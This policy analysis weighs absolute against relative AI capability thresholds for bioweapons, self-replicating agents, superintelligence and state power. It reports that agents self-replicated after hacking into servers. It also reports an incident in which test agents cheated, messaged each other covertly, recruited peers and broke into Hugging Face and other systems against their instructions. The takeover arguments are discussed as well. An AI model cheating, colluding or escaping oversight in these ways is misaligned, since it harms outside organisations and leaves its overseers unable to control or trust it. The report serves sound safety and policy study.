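Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. That comparison does not establish that Beam is safe by a fixed standard. The company also asked 20 people to use either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, but the study was small and produced no statistically significant result, and none of the participants entered a laboratory.

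Nobody has repeated the 2025 laboratory trial with one of these models. On the available evidence, open-weight models have probably reached the level at which OpenAI began taking precautions, but it is still uncertain whether they can guide a novice through the whole process of making a weapon.

There has been no known catastrophe in the meantime. In October, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a prediction, though it noted that AI developers and government institutes consider it credible. A year without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the chance of an attack were 5% a year, 19 years in 20 would pass without one.

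### States, small groups and the countries that shelter them

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire virologists. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its programme, decades before chatbots existed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, AI is likely to give specialists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and it can help people from neighbouring fields bridge gaps in their knowledge. If a non-party crosses the novice threshold, that therefore reveals little about what its government can do.

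Good advice matters much more for small groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s failed. It lacked the right expertise, so good advice might have made a difference. Lone attackers may lack both the resources and the expertise.

A non-party can make such a group more dangerous even without releasing a model, because its government may shelter the group or fail to notice it. A sheltered group could have the laboratory, materials and eight undisturbed weeks that participants in the 2025 trial were given. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the central tasks under those conditions, although the tasks were simplified and separate. Members should therefore worry more about a weak open-weight model in a country that tolerates such groups than about a strong one in a country that polices its laboratories.

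The remedies for lone attackers and states also differ. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which others have to deter. Deterrence requires that investigators can trace an attack to the state responsible and that its leaders believe they would suffer for it, but it does not require AI parity.

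States have more to gain from models that cross the expert threshold, because they already have people who can make known agents and their gain would come from new ones. The leading companies are still looking for ways to measure whether a model could help create new agents. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test, based on 21 results that academics had not yet published, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another test grades the originality of the methods a model invents for computational biology problems. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

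SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step up in biological capability compared with earlier models. If the leaders have not yet reached the expert threshold, members still have the time until the leaders reach it, plus the whole lag before a non-party does, to prepare.

### How long the defences take

Those who favour a relative threshold reply that the leaders' AI will also speed up defence. They expect stronger models to help doctors recognise an outbreak sooner and laboratories design treatments faster. How much this helps depends on which steps in the response are slow.

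Designing the COVID-19 vaccines took far less time than testing, manufacturing and distributing them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Britain was the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in early December, almost eleven months after the genome was published. Even a perfect AI system could have saved only a few days on the initial design. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the time. Distribution then added further delay, and at the end of 2021 only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

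CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines, has since set a target of 100 days from identifying a new virus to having a vaccine ready for use. AI might help meet that target by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping researchers prepare vaccines in advance for whole families of viruses. But 100 days is still a long time in a pandemic, and factories would then have to produce billions of doses.

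A lead in AI also helps less with developing vaccines than with repairing software. A leading model can find the software flaw that an attacker would later exploit, but defenders cannot use it to learn which virus an attacker will choose. Work on a vaccine against a particular agent often cannot begin until people are ill, so a lead of months is of almost no use.

Masks, clean indoor air and disease surveillance work against many agents, so governments can start on them before a leading model reaches a threshold. When they start matters more here than the length of the lag. Suppose a government needs two years to build these defences and the lag is six months. If it waits until the leaders cross the threshold, its people are exposed for 18 months. Starting 18 months earlier would avoid that exposure.

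Checks on DNA orders are the biological defence most like software. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences without using AI, but attackers may use AI to evade the checks. Reflection AI tested how well AI agents could design orders that would pass screening and still be usable. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46%. The test covered ten sequences, used AI judges and involved no DNA orders, so the score is not the chance of deceiving a real supplier.

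A lead does help here, because the leaders could run the same test with stronger models, find the weaknesses in the screening software, and send every supplier an update before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model. Their models can also refuse to help attackers. SecureBio reported that every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused this task, and that OpenAI fixed an early version that had rarely refused when its outer filters were off. Beam never refused in the Reflection test.

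But an attacker needs to find only one supplier that does not screen orders. If that supplier is in a country outside the agreement, members cannot close the gap by improving their own software. They might do more for their own safety by paying that country's suppliers to screen orders than by widening their lead in AI.

### Which parts of the threshold are fixed

The help that a person with a given education needs to make a known agent does not change when a better model appears elsewhere, so members can define this part of the threshold without knowing who leads or by how much. They should define it by what users achieve, as OpenAI's wording does, because models outscored experts on exams long before anyone could show that novices were succeeding. Members would still have to lower the threshold if laboratories that take orders online became common and did not check their customers, because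 a novice would then need less help from a model.

How many people a biological attack would kill depends on how well prepared the target is. But a contagious disease could spread by plane from the least prepared member to the others, so members cannot each set a threshold to suit their own defences. A shared threshold has to reflect the weakest member's defences, and members could raise it only after exercises showed that those defences work.

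The expert threshold depends even more on preparation, since nobody can stockpile a specific vaccine against an agent that does not exist yet. Broad defences such as masks would still help. Members that have prepared such defences could tolerate a more capable non-party than members that have only a better AI model.

If open-weight models have already crossed the novice threshold, that threshold no longer distinguishes one country outside the agreement from another. Members can still use it to decide how soon their own suppliers must screen every DNA order and how soon their own stockpiles must be full. For sanctions or other pressure on a non-party, the relevant biological threshold is now the expert one, together with evidence that the country is sheltering people who want to make a weapon.

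## Self-replicating and uncontrolled AI

An AI system capable of autonomous replication could spread from computer to computer like a contagious virus, whatever happens to the person who released it. Defenders would have to find every copy to stop it. For this reason, many people treat autonomous replication as an absolute threshold, but whether the copies survive also depends on who is trying to remove them.

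### What an AI system would have to do

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, breaks autonomous replication into four abilities. The system must obtain its own weights, which may mean taking them from a developer's guarded machines. It must get the money or computing power to run more copies. It must install itself on new machines and start working there. Finally, it must keep its access to those machines and avoid human control for long periods.

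To replicate itself, a model first needs a copy of its weights. Obtaining one is trivial when a laboratory in a country outside the agreement has published the weights, because there is no developer security to get past.

### From copying to breaking in

The first well-known demonstrations tested little more than copying. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that agents running on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan team gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each. Eleven managed to start a separate, running copy without help. The smallest model among these eleven had 14 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer.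 The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters.

The systems copied themselves to a machine they could already reach. They didn't have to earn money, break in, or hide from anyone.

RepliBench covers more of the process, but tests each ability separately. AISI reasons that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate in the real world, but one that passes them all still might not manage the whole sequence. In early 2025, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Every model failed the identity check required to open an ordinary bank account.

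By summer 2025, two models had scored over 60% on a subset of 11 of these tests, compared with under 5% for the best model of early 2023, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

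In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
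| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages leave out refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so the Claude and GPT agents copied an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead of themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a longer run, after a single human instruction, the same model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

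Each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so the results are weak evidence about well-run networks. The agents were also following instructions. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI system escaping control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. A criminal could also deliberately start a self-replicating population, which might keep running after the criminal lost interest in it.

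A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm (a malicious program that spreads by copying itself) that uses an AI agent to choose its attacks. If a computer resists one copy, other copies attack it in different ways, and the worm has no central controller for defenders to take offline. Import AI (2026) suggested that people may need to release their own AI agents to defend the internet against such worms.

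As these abilities improved, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

### Whether a population of copies could last

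In 2024 METR introduced "rogue replication" as a distinct class of threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the feared result as a population of agents that sustains itself after its original task is over and that nobody has the authority to shut down everywhere. A company can cap how many agents it runs and how much they spend, but these caps stop working once the agents leave its machines.

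A single working copy is far from such a population. Each copy must pay for its machine or stay hidden on it, and must make more than one further copy on average before someone removes it. The Palisade tests ended soon after the copies were running, so they don't show how long the copies would have survived attempts to remove them.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat this as a problem of population growth. Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b a month, and that copies disappear at a rate of d a month because defenders find them, stolen passwords expire or money runs out. A population that starts with N copies then has this many after t months:

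N × e^((b − d) × t)

The number of copies of a self-replicating AI system grows only if the rate at which each copy makes new ones (b) is greater than the rate at which each is shut down (d). Starting from 1,000 copies, with monthly rates of b = 0.6 and d = 0.4, there are about 11,000 copies after a year. If defenders raise d to 0.7, only about 300 are left after a year, even though the AI system is equally capable.

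Defenders can also reduce b by securing the machines that the copies would break into. If they halve b to 0.3 and d stays at 0.4, the population also falls to about 300.

Autonomous replication is therefore only partly an absolute threshold. A system that can't copy itself has b = 0, so its population can't grow however weak the defences are. Above that minimum, growth depends on the defenders. Suppose their tools improve as the frontier advances, so that d starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 each month, while the escaped copies don't improve. The population peaks at about 1,500 after four months and falls to about 300 by the end of the year. Supporters of a relative threshold would hope for this result. But the copies might improve too, for instance by switching to newer open-weight models. If b also rises by 0.05 a month, the gap between the two rates stays the same, and there are 11,000 copies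 after a year, as before.

A shrinking population can still last for years. With b = 0.6 and d = 0.7, the expected number of copies takes almost six years to fall from 1,000 to one. If the remaining copies found a better model during that time, they could start to multiply again.

The removal rate also varies by country. Suppose 500 copies run in member states, where d is 0.7, and 500 run in a non-party with few defenders, where d is 0.4. After a year there are about 150 copies in the member states and 5,500 in the non-party, and those in the non-party can keep attacking computers in the member states. A country that has never trained a model can therefore endanger members if it is poor at removing rogue AI. Members could reduce this danger more by helping such a country secure its networks than by extending their own lead.

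### Why a small test can miss the danger

In the basic model, the initial number of copies doesn't affect whether the population grows, but it does if the copies work together. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group is more likely to succeed at breaking into new machines, since its members can divide the search and share what they find. There may then be a critical size, below which the population dies out and above which it grows.

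In their example, 16 agents working together succeed in 10% of attempts, but the population needs a success rate of 20% to make up for its losses. Each doubling of the population makes failure about 2.4% less likely. The success rate therefore reaches 20% at

16 × ((1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20))^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might call the model safe, even though a population of 500 would grow. Defenders can strongly influence the critical size. If they removed agents a quarter faster, the population would need a success rate of 25%, and the critical size would rise to about 2,900.

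Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near its critical size. They assume that the agents never run short of machines to take over, and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions make growth more likely in the theory than it would be in practice.

Even so, developers already run far more agents together than they have tested for this danger. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem, but has published results on hacking-related tasks only for teams of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how the group's abilities change. Members of an agreement would have the same difficulty with a non-party's model, since testing a few copies can't rule out growth in a large population.

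### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although no human had told them to. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

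Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and hoped to learn how to fool it from Hugging Face's systems. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

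The scorer made no such check. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The first message dates from 12 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The company took the affected system offline on 5 July, after an outage, and restarted its tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its own models to the break-in until 20 July.

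The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

This was not autonomous replication. New agents were recruited through the message board, which Crawley and Tanaka would count as growth, but OpenAI had started all of them and was paying for the computers they ran on. The attack had weakened considerably by 13 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. In terms of the growth model, the agents had shown that they could break into well-defended systems and cooperate, but not that they could keep themselves running.

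Other developers had less serious incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The models had been given a fictional hacking exercise and told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Confusion about what was real therefore explains more of their behaviour than it does in OpenAI's case, where the agents knew they were attacking a real company. It explains less of a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it access.

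*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents from the same summer as the Hugging Face attack. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned behaviour by its agents.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. It would do so through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He raised this as a worry in an essay arguing for slower development, and gave no probability or calculation. The agents would have to take and keep control of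 machines faster than people could recover them. The models AISI tested in 2025 were weak at persistence, and nobody has published a comparable test of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Leaders as a source of the danger

All of these incidents happened at leading companies or in tests of their models. None of them would have triggered a relative threshold, which measures how far non-parties are from the frontier, because the models responsible were at the frontier. An absolute threshold would have applied to members first and to non-parties some months later.

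OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If the best open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, as they have in AISI's hacking tests, they will reach the level of July's agents between November 2026 and February 2027. That estimate is rough because the measured lags are for public models, and OpenAI never released the main model in the attack.

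OpenAI took eight days to discover the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, and a laboratory in a country outside the agreement might take longer. But much of the attack depended on the large number of agents, and few laboratories elsewhere have enough chips to start tens of thousands at once. The risk of a similar accident is therefore highest in countries with both strong models and a lot of computing power, for now mainly the United States, followed by China.

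Members who want their lead to raise the removal rate would also have to give defenders access to the strongest models before an emergency. Otherwise, defenders might have to use a weaker model, as Hugging Face's staff did.

### One misaligned superintelligence

A population of today's agents could do great damage, but people could probably recover from it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could not recover from a superintelligence, because everyone would die if anyone anywhere built one with methods like today's.

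They argue that developers adjust an AI system's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, so the aims it ends up with may be quite different from the ones they wanted. A superintelligence with such aims would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would succeed because it would be far more capable than they are.

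If this is right, the danger doesn't depend on which country builds the system or how far that country is behind the leaders. The threshold is absolute and applies everywhere, including inside the member states. A country that reached it two years after the leaders would be as dangerous as the leaders had been, assuming the leaders' systems hadn't already killed everyone.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to the first step. OpenAI did not want agents that cheat, yet it found that a training run behind its internal model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. METR has seen the same tendency more widely, finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*). But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Their behaviour is evidence that developers can't yet control their systems' goals,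 and much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have goals incompatible with human survival.

The main reply is that if the leaders had stronger systems that behaved well, those systems could watch for a weaker, misaligned superintelligence, secure computers against it, and shut down its copies. The strategy-stealing assumption supports a version of this reply, since well-behaved systems with more resources could copy any strategy that worked for the misaligned one.

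Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker. He was writing about rivalry between states, in which each side's systems obey their owners. A misaligned system could change the ratio by hijacking its opponents' computers.

Containment would work only if several things were true:

- The leaders' strongest systems behave well, and go on doing so when a misaligned system tries to persuade or deceive them.
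- The leaders detect the misaligned system before it has finished preparing an attack.
- No attack exists that would be both decisive and impossible to defend against, such as an engineered pandemic for which nobody is ready.
- The defending systems may act wherever the misaligned one is running, including in countries outside the agreement.

The Hugging Face attack is a bad sign for the first condition. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Systems meant to guard against a misaligned AI might join it instead. However, the agents in the attack ran on only two models from one company, and nobody had trained them as guards. Researchers could test this directly by asking guard models from several developers to police a misaligned swarm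 in a sealed network and counting how many join it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on different assumptions, namely that developers can't give a superintelligence safe aims in time and that a single such system could defeat everything people and other AI systems can do to stop it. If the leaders could give their superintelligence safe aims, a lagging country's misaligned system might face stronger opponents. If they couldn't, their own superintelligence would be the first danger, and their lead would only make that danger arrive sooner.

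The disagreement therefore depends more on whether the leaders can make their own systems safe than on how far behind the outsiders are. But if an agreement forbids its members from building superintelligence, they will have no stronger system to contain one built outside the agreement. They would have to prevent any non-party from building one, which means treating superintelligence as an absolute threshold even if they think containment could have worked.

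## Military and economic power: where the gap itself is the danger

When states compete for power, a state's strength matters only relative to that of its rivals. A drone that finds and destroys tanks without a pilot could win a battle against an army with no defense against it, but might achieve little against an army with better drones. The level of capability that makes such a drone dangerous changes whenever the other side improves, so a relative threshold is the natural choice for harms of this kind.

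The main military and economic dangers from a gap in capability are coercion (getting one's way by threatening others), military defeat, and economic dominance so great that rivals can never catch up. A country outside the agreement poses little threat of any of these if it is far behind the members. If it matches them, members can no longer count on winning a conflict, and if it pulls ahead, it may be able to dictate terms.

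Distance from the frontier can still be the wrong gap to measure. Suppose a non-party is two years behind the United States, and a neighbouring member of the agreement is five years behind. That member faces an opponent three years ahead of it and is safe only if the United States would defend it. Members that judge a non-party by its distance from the frontier assume that the leaders will protect the weaker members.

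### When a lead keeps growing

Followers have usually caught up with the leaders in new technologies. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) asked when followers would fail to catch up in artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do any work a person can. He says a country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income keep widening and the follower cannot restore the balance in time without a large outside shock.

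His model tracks two rival economies and three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads and the follower copies the leader, which narrows the gaps. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, mostly affects how fast incomes diverge.

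In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over. If T is the technology gap and D the gap in use, then

change in T per year = β × D − a × T

change in D per year = ρ × T − b × D

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. The rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves are a and b. If both are positive, the lead still grows whenever

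β × ρ > a × b

If a and b are both 0.2 and the leader starts equally far ahead in technology and use, both gaps halve about every seven years when β and ρ are 0.1, and double about every seven years when β and ρ are 0.3. Sytsma measures gaps as logarithms, so two doublings of a gap turn a twofold advantage into a sixteenfold one.

The lead also grows if a is negative, which means that better AI speeds up AI research more than copying helps the follower. This is often called an intelligence explosion. A chip shortage can slow the leader, but it can also shut the follower out if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware.

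Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time. The lead faded in about 21% of runs. In about 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If such a leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need at least ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending. In the remaining 28%, the lead grew much more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

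The 51% depends on the range Sytsma chose for the strength of AI self-improvement, so it is not the probability that a leader will dominate. Sytsma drew evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values produce an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Roughly 1,500 runs should have had no explosion, and only 82 of those, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. The model is therefore good evidence that a lead could become permanent without an intelligence explosion, but not that this is likely.

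Lengthening the head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the lead faded. It mainly made the growing leads more extreme. A three-month lead that compounds may therefore be more dangerous than a two-year lead that doesn't, and members can't tell which they face if they only measure the lead in months. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly AI use and hardware investment are growing, and how much the models improve from being used.

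He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to restrict the leader's chips and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Members that had slowed their own AI development could become the follower. They would have a better chance of preventing a large gap if they acted when a non-party caught up than if they waited to see whether its lead lasted.

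The model assumes that AI can replace any worker and always does what its owner wants. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. If it did get easier, the gap might become very large but would eventually stop growing. The model covers only income, so it doesn't address whether a much richer country could force others to obey it.

### Deterring states and denying terrorists

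In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence for rival powers and a different policy for terrorists. If a state tried to dominate the others with AI, they would sabotage its project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks or by bombing its data centres. Since every power can expect this, none should dare to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

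The threshold for provoking sabotage is mostly relative, because it depends on whether a country is trying to get far ahead. It applies to the members' own projects as much as to a non-party's. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to sabotage a project whose owner might lose control of it, and that danger doesn't depend on who is ahead.

A terrorist group has no data centres that others could threaten, so the strategy is to deny it the capability by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. Open-weight models make this much harder. Denial amounts to an absolute threshold because it applies however far ahead the superpowers are. Hendrycks and colleagues put small pariah states in the same class as terrorists. On their approach, members would judge a large non-party by whether it was trying to dominate them, and a small hostile one by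 whether it could get dangerous AI at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", its rivals could not retaliate even with nuclear weapons, perhaps because AI had located all their submarines and mobile missile launchers or made the state's missile defence reliable.

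The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will bring such a monopoly. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that calls for an absolute threshold.

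If he is right, a nuclear-armed member that fell behind might lose wealth and influence but would probably not be conquered. Members without nuclear weapons would need an ally willing to risk a nuclear war for them. Space could be a harder test of his argument. In notes to a November 2026 podcast, Forethought, a research organisation, raises the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and asks whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build that capability but not use it, though its rivals would have to trust it not to.

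Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack first.

### Nine times the computing power

In October 2026 Parrack examined whether the United States could slow its frontier research, while continuing to use AI, without losing its advantage over China. He concluded that it probably could, because that advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power, rather than from a few months' lead in research.

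Some of this advantage speeds up research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But researchers have to wait for one another's results, and Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research only about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. His figures fit research speed growing with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could then match its counterpart's speed with under a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

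The advantage is larger when countries deploy AI, because many jobs can run side by side. If China had 100 AI workers, the United States could have 900. If China used 40 of its workers for hacking, the United States could assign five defenders to each attacker and still have 700 workers against China's remaining 60. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

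These ratios assume that one chip's worth of AI work is equally useful on both sides. Having more defenders helps most when they can divide up the work, as in searching software for flaws. Five defenders per attacker are much less reassuring if a single successful attack would be decisive.

Parrack also warns that the American lead in models is largely an illusion if China can steal or copy them. The leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state, and he thinks slowing down would give time to improve their security.

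He considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. If four Chinese laboratories of equal size merged, they would have slightly more compute than the leading American laboratory, although the United States as a whole would still have nine times as much as China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that the compute a country can concentrate in one laboratory matters more than its national total. It says China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 processors, but that a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. Pooling could therefore let China match American models for a while, but it would leave fewer chips for other work.

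Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States goes slowly. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the current controls don't protect the American advantage in compute. Nvidia's H200, for example, has about 32% more processing power than the best Chinese chip. If China bought enough foreign chips to double its compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from nine to one to four and a half to one, even if China's own factories made no progress.

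The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, has argued that a country that falls behind may never recover, because better AI builds better AI (quoted in Thiessen (2026), *The AI danger that matters most?*). Sytsma models this feedback as an intelligence explosion. With Parrack's figures, China's lead would keep growing only if its better models sped up research by a factor of more than 1.9, enough to outweigh the American advantage in chips. Nobody has measured whether a lead of a few months could speed up research that much.

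### Months, capability and compute

Estimates of the American compute advantage over China vary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one and the American lead in models at six to nine months. On these figures, China is far behind in compute but close behind in models.

Suppose the members stop improving their models and a non-party six months behind catches up, but still has only a ninth of the members' compute. Equal models may be enough to make it dangerous if the contest is to discover one decisive weapon. The members would remain well ahead in a contest to run factories or defend thousands of networks, because they could run nine times as many copies. A non-party with more compute than the members but models a year behind might look harmless until it stole a leading model and ran more copies than the members could.

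A lead in months can mislead too, because the same lag means a wider capability gap when research is faster. None of these measures covers everything that wins wars. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that someone also has to mine the minerals, generate the power, build the drones and organise the units that use them. China could be using AI in more factories even if the United States had the better model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than frontier capability. For military power, a sensible relative threshold would compare forces in a particular conflict rather than positions on a general index. An example is whether one side's drones could defeat the other's air defences.

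### How judging by the gap can feed a race

If two countries each feel safe only when they are six months ahead of the other, at least one of them will always feel unsafe. Whatever one does to protect itself increases the danger to the other, so both have a reason to speed up. An absolute threshold doesn't create this conflict, because both can stay below a fixed level at the same time. Relative thresholds create it when members define safety as having a lead, but not when each country only wants to be no more than six months behind, because both can then be satisfied near parity.

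An American lead might also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can safely test this prediction about how Chinese leaders would think, but it follows the same reasoning as the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

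Bauschard also questions whether a lead in AI brings domination. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that if China led in AI, it could militarily dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and whether the other side could counter it. He agrees, however, that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

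He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because the passage he quotes mentions the danger that Chinese developers will lose control, and treats military domination as what might happen if they keep it.

His main criticism is stronger. Sytsma's model provides some of the missing steps from a small lead to lasting wealth, but mostly for cases with an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't cover military power. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that might turn a lead into military power, but don't show that AI can produce them. Fearon gives reasons to think that nuclear weapons would prevent a lead from having that effect. A large lead is still worth worrying about, since a danger can be serious without being proven, but members have little basis for treating a lead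 of a few months as decisive.

### The case for keeping a lead

People who favor keeping a lead argue in response that it makes agreement more likely. A country has little reason to accept limits if it expects to win a race, but may prefer a deal if it expects to lose. Anthropic, which sells frontier models and would face more competition if the lead shrank, describes two scenarios for 2028. It thinks the United States is more likely to engage successfully with China on safety in the scenario where the United States has tightened export controls and so kept its compute advantage.

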